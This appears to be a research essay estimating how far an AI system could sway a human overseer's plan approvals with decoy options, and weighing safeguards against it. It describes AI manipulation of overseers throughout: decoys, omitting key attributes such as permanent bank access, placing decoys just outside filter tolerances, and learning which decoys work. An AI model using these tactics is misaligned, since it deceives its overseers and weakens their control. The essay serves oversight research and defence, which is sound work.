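The closest evidence comes from search engines. In *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction*, Chen and Sakai (2023) analysed two public datasets of search behaviour. People were more likely to click a document when it had a decoy, and the document could also get a higher usefulness score. Nobody planted the decoys, so something else about the documents could explain the difference, as with the supermarket wines.

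A later paper with the same main title, *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024), describes an experiment by Eickhoff on paid assessors who judged whether documents were relevant. When they saw two irrelevant documents and one was distinctly worse, they tended to rate the better one as more relevant. This is closer to oversight because the assessors were grading, and the decoy raised their rating of a document they should have marked down. However, the large experiment on a flight-booking site tested recommended options and found no attraction effect.

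### How the case compares with the known conditions

A scorecard is close to the format in which decoys work best. Brendl and colleagues describe the effect as large when people see the options as numbers, and the manager sees only numbers. The three columns have different units, so she can't add them up. If she has never weighed a failed payday against $30,000, she may have no settled view for the decoy to overcome. She may also have to defend her decision to a finance director, and Simonson's students were about twice as susceptible when they expected an audience. The AI system also controls the order of the options, and changing the order shifted the target's relative share by about 10 points in online consumer choices.

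Other features of the case make the decoy less likely to work. A manager who has been through a failed payday may choose plan B regardless of the other options. A manager who approves plans every week gets practice, and Huber found no attraction effect among practised respondents. Managers can also reject all three plans or ask for more, which most participants in these experiments could not do.

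Suspicion should matter more here than in a single purchase, because the overseer sees many lists from the same source. One pointless plan looks like an accident, but if a slightly worse copy of the cheapest plan appears every week, she may start to distrust the system, as Bogard's participants distrusted sellers. Making the copy trivially better on one attribute would probably avoid much of that suspicion.

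It is unclear whether a long conversation with the system would make the overseer more susceptible to decoys. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make six decisions through a chatbot. They tested for the framing effect (choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently) and a preference for the status quo, but did not test decoys. A more demanding conversation beforehand strengthened these biases in some cases. Fatigue could instead weaken the attraction effect, because a tired overseer might compare fewer plans, and most explanations of the effect require people to compare the decoy with the target.

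### The estimate

Percentage points are awkward to carry from one choice to another, because an option that already has 90% of choices cannot gain 20 points. Log-odds avoid this problem. For an option with a choice share of p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a share of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2.

In *The Limits of Attraction*, a decoy raised the target's share from 14% to 28% in one study of numeric gambles and from 21% to 37% in another. These are shifts of 0.87 and 0.79 in log-odds. In the first television study, the share rose from 33% to 57%, a shift of 0.99. The three shifts average about 0.9, which multiplies the odds of choosing the target by about 2.5. An effect of that size on an overseer would raise the target's share from 50% to about 71%, from 10% to 21%, or from 2% to 5%.

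This is a high estimate because it uses only the successes. The same series included two other numbers-only comparisons. The target's share barely moved in the large television rerun (a shift of −0.05) and rose from 43% to 51% in the choice of download server (0.32). The average shift across all five comparisons is about 0.6, which would raise the target's share from 50% to about 65%. The consumer choices that Hasan and colleagues studied imply a gain of about 7 percentage points over an even split, and the wine purchases that Devine and colleagues analysed imply a gain of 1 or 2.

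The table applies these shifts to 200 choices and shows how many more times the overseer would pick the target.

| Basis for the estimate | Gain on an even split | Extra choices, starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments that found no effect | 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wine purchases | 1 point | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Online consumer choices | 7 points | 14 | 6 | 1 |
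| All five numeric comparisons | 15 points | 30 | 14 | 3 |
| The three successes | 21 points | 42 | 23 | 6 |

The figures above zero depend on several assumptions:

- The shift in log-odds is the same whatever the target's starting share. Farmer's gambles suggest that it shrinks as the target gets worse, so the last two columns are probably too high.
- A group's share can stand for one person's probability. If 14% of a crowd chooses a risky gamble, this may mean that 14% of them like risk, not that each person would choose it one time in seven.
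- The overseer responds like the participants in these studies, most of whom made imaginary choices about things that were not their job.
- The decoy works as well on the 200th list as on the first.
- The AI system can always find a real plan that the target dominates and the competitor does not, and the overseer almost never picks it.
- The overseer has to choose something from the list.

Most of these assumptions make the estimate too high. Zero is a realistic low estimate because many experiments with real products found no effect. A decoy could even backfire, but a system that tracked approvals could stop using one that did.

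The number of close decisions matters as much as the size of the shift. If the overseer is torn on only 40 of the 200 lists and certain about the rest, a 15-point shift adds 6 target choices, not 30.

A small shift would also be undetectable in the results. Two hundred tosses of a fair coin typically give about 7 heads more or fewer than 100, so nobody could tell 102 choices of the target out of 200 from chance. A total of 130 would stand out, but only to someone who knew the split should have been even.

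### What the overseer loses

A decoy changes the most choices when the overseer is indifferent between the target and the competitor, and those changes leave her no worse off by her own standards. This is why the students in the paint experiment lost so little.

The loss isn't greatest at an even split, though. It depends on two things:

expected loss = extra chance of choosing the target × how much worse the target is

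Suppose the log-odds reflect how much better the overseer thinks the competitor is, and that she picks the target only by mistake. With a constant shift of 0.9, the expected loss from the decoy is greatest when she would otherwise pick the target about 14% of the time. The decoy then causes 15 extra mistakes per 100 choices. If she would otherwise pick the target 2% of the time, each mistake is about twice as bad, but the decoy causes only 3 extra mistakes per 100 choices. If the shift shrinks as the gap widens, as Farmer's results suggest, the maximum expected loss is smaller and occurs closer to an even split.

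This reassurance fails if the plans differ in something the scores leave out. Suppose plan A gives the AI system permanent access to the company's bank account, while plan B has an employee release each payment. The trade-off between cost and risk looks nearly even to the manager, so she is at her most susceptible to a decoy, and the scorecard doesn't show what she would give up by choosing plan A. If she knew about the permanent access, she would reject plan A by her own standards.

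In that case the omission accounts for most of the shift in the manager's choice. A manager who knew about the bank account might not be torn between the plans, and the decoy would then have little effect. An AI system that writes the list could also leave out plan B, so that nobody could choose it. Decoys would be more useful to a system whose overseer expects to see plan B and checks the figures.

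A small shift could still matter if one approval has lasting effects. A shift of one percentage point would add two target choices over 200 office purchases, which is trivial, but it would also raise the chance of approval by one point in a single decision about permanent access.

### Learning which options to add

The estimates so far assume a fixed type of decoy. An AI system that learned from past choices might find better ones.

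Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that a program can learn to steer people in a simple game. Participants repeatedly chose between two squares and found out each time whether they had won a reward. The program set in advance which squares would give a reward, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Training the program on live participants would have taken too long, so Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 earlier players and trained the program on that network.

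The trained program then played against 157 people, who chose its target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards. It put the target's rewards where people were likely to find them, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose it. People were somewhat harder to steer than the 76% predicted from the fitted network would suggest.

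A gain of 20 points is close to the top of the range for decoys, but the program achieved it by controlling what people experienced after choosing, without ever adding an option. Someone reading a scorecard gets no rewards to learn from, or learns the outcome months later.

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, dealt with the options themselves. They asked which alternatives to add to a list so that as many people as possible prefer a chosen target to the other original options. One of the models they used lets every option z change the appeal of every other option x:

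appeal of x in a set = basic appeal of x + sum of the pulls p(z, x) from the options in the set

The probability of choosing x is then proportional to e raised to its appeal. A decoy is an option with little appeal of its own, a positive pull on the target, and little or no pull on the competitor. A pull of 0.9 on the target would give the high estimate above. The program can estimate the pulls from past choices without a theory of why decoys work.

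Tomlinson and Benson proved that finding the best additions is NP-hard in general under models like this one, so no known method solves every large case quickly. That gives an overseer little protection, because a system adding one or two plans from 20 spares has only 210 combinations to try. Tomlinson and Benson also found that promoting one option can be easier than bringing a group into agreement or dividing it.

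They fitted their models to data on transport, insurance and online shopping, and their algorithms beat a simple baseline. But the fitted models supplied the predicted preferences, and nobody showed the new lists to people, so the result depends on the models being right about those lists.

Newer work has made it easier to predict a person's choices. Pilli and Nallur gave language models a person's demographic details and earlier conversation, and asked them to predict that person's choice. Results were mixed, but including the conversation made predictions significantly more accurate in several of the six problems, and the models reproduced the group's overall biases. The GPT-4 family did better than GPT-5. A system might therefore guess who is easy to influence without a long record of their choices. The models did not select options, though, and there seems to be no published test of a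 system that learned to pick decoys and then tried them on people.

Castillo's results suggest that an AI could shift more choices by fitting the decoy to the person, because some of the participants who responded to dominance were moved more by nearby decoys and others by distant ones. Aiming decoys only at these participants, about a third of the total, would not shift more choices, since a fixed decoy already reaches them, but it would leave fewer pointless plans for everyone else to notice.

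A system would be slow to learn from one overseer which decoys work. If it tried two kinds of decoy on 100 lists each, chance alone would typically separate the results by about 7 points, so it could recognise only a large difference. A system that pools the choices of thousands of overseers could detect smaller differences. A system could also come to use decoys without trying to manipulate anyone. If developers train it to get its plans approved, and lists with a decoy win slightly more approvals for the plans it favours, training could reinforce adding decoys. This is an inference, and no experiment seems to have tested it.

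### Adding options compared with talking

An AI system that can talk to the overseer has other ways to influence her. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to rate four options before and after a conversation with an assistant built on GPT-4o. Some rated products such as fitness trackers, and others rated ways to handle emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. In every case, one option was best for the user described and three were harmful.

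One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden aim, earning 100 points if the user picked a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics.

In the product choices, 61% of decisions got worse after people talked to the second assistant, compared with 28% after they talked to the helpful one. (These figures come from the paper's results, but its abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. The list of tactics did not significantly change these rates.

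The 11 listed tactics included flattery, false urgency, guilt and invented evidence, but not decoys. The assistants could not have added a decoy because the four options were fixed. A ban on invented facts would not have prevented most of what the third assistant did. In the product choices, about 30% of its replies associated the harmful option with pleasure, 23% diverted attention from its drawbacks, and 4% fabricated information.

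The gap of about 30 points in both kinds of choice is larger than the highest estimate of a decoy's effect, but the two aren't directly comparable. Sabour and colleagues counted any move to a harmful option, even from another harmful option, and the choices were hypothetical. Still, the comparison suggests that a system free to argue its case would hardly need a decoy. A decoy matters more when the overseer sees only a scorecard, or when someone checks the system's arguments but not which plans it proposes.

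Influence through conversation may also be easier to notice. In the product choices, 13% of people who used the second assistant and 29% of those who used the third said, without being asked directly, that they had noticed signs of influence. None of those who used the helpful assistant did.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to delete dominated plans before the overseer sees the list. A program can do this by comparing every pair of plans, and it would remove plan C. *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence for this safeguard. Participants saw scatterplots in which the position of inferior options affected their choice between the best ones. Highlighting the best options weakened the bias without eliminating it, while a tool that let people remove options strongly reduced it. The paper also notes that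 teaching people about their biases typically has little success, which counts against relying on training for overseers.

However, automatic deletion has a large gap. If plan C cost $39,500 instead of $45,000, it would be $500 cheaper than plan A, so A would no longer dominate it and a strict filter would keep it. Such a filter would also have kept the $339 television, a decoy that worked even though it cost $11 less than its target.

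The filter could ignore differences too small to matter. A 5% tolerance on price would have removed the $339 television, which was only 3% cheaper. But someone has to set a tolerance for every attribute, and a system with access to the tolerance can place its decoys just outside it. The filter can also delete a plan that is better in some way the scores don't measure. Plan C, for example, might be the only one that keeps the AI system out of the bank account. The overseer should therefore be able to see the deleted plans on request, after she has made a provisional choice.

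Another approach is to add an option instead of removing one. *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Teppan and Felfernig in which a second decoy, placed beside the competitor, reduced the effect of the first. Teppan and Felfernig proposed this because it can be hard to say which options are decoys, especially when nothing dominates them. However, this makes the list longer, with two useless plans on it, and whoever adds the second decoy still has to work out which plan the first was helping.

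Jeong and colleagues tested whether charts could reduce the decoy's effect. Their 468 participants made four choices, such as between magazine subscriptions. Excluding people who chose the decoy, the target's share across all formats was 54% without a decoy and 65% with one. When the options were shown in a plain table, the decoy raised the target's share by about 20 points, judging by the published test statistic. With bar charts, the decoy had no significant effect.

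This is weak evidence that bar charts remove the attraction effect. Each group had only about 50 people, and one of the two kinds of bar chart came close to showing an effect (p = 0.08). Hasan and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found a clear attraction effect in bar graphs, though a smaller one than in tables.

Choosing in pairs keeps the decoy off the screen while the overseer compares plans A and B. No experiment seems to have tested this as a safeguard, but two earlier results suggest how to set it up. Soltani and colleagues removed one of three gambles before people chose between the remaining two, and a distant decoy still influenced the choice. So the overseer should see the pair before she sees the full list. In the Which? study, some people who had settled on a package by choosing in pairs switched when they saw a list with a decoy. They may just have changed their minds,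 but it would be safer to make the paired choice final.

Comparing every pair of plans takes time, because four plans make six pairs and ten make 45. A knockout tournament needs only nine comparisons for ten plans, but the result may depend on which plans are paired first, and the AI system should not decide that.

To test whether a plan affected a choice, the manager can choose again with that plan removed. If the manager picks A from the full list and B once C is gone, C affected the choice when it should not have, since it was never a serious candidate. But people may repeat their earlier answer, as Huber and colleagues suspected of the students who chose again after two weeks. It would be better to give the shorter list to a second person who has not seen the full one. Two people can disagree for many reasons, so this works better as an occasional audit across many decisions than as a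 check on any one of them. It also doubles the work on every decision it covers.

Setting the attribute weights first goes furthest in principle. Before seeing any plans, the manager states how much she would pay to reduce the risk of a failed payday by one percentage point. If the answer is w, in thousands of dollars, each plan has a total cost of

total = cost + w × risk

Plan A comes to 40 + 4w and plan B to 70 + w, so A is better if w is below 10 and B is better if w is above 10. Both take six weeks, so time doesn't affect the choice. Plan C doesn't enter into this comparison. A ranking with fixed weights satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so neither dominated nor near-dominated decoys change how the other options are ordered.

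People might not stick to their weights. The student who switched supermarkets in Simonson's study didn't. So the weights would have to be binding, or the overseer would at least have to explain any departure from them. Many people would also struggle to put a number on how bad a failed payday would be. If the manager can only say "somewhere between 8 and 12", the formula can't choose between A and B, and a decoy could still tip the decision. An AI system that has the weights in advance can also design its preferred plan to win by a small margin.

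If the reviewer is a program, it can score each plan without seeing the others. Rajput and colleagues decided beforehand to call this method harmless to accuracy only if they could rule out a loss of 2 points or more, and Jev's accuracy fell by far more than that.

None of these safeguards covers attributes missing from the scorecard, where a decoy could do the most harm. To cover them, someone other than the AI system has to decide what every plan must report, such as what access it gives the system and whether the company can reverse it. This gives the overseer more columns to read, but it protects her against selective information as well as decoys.
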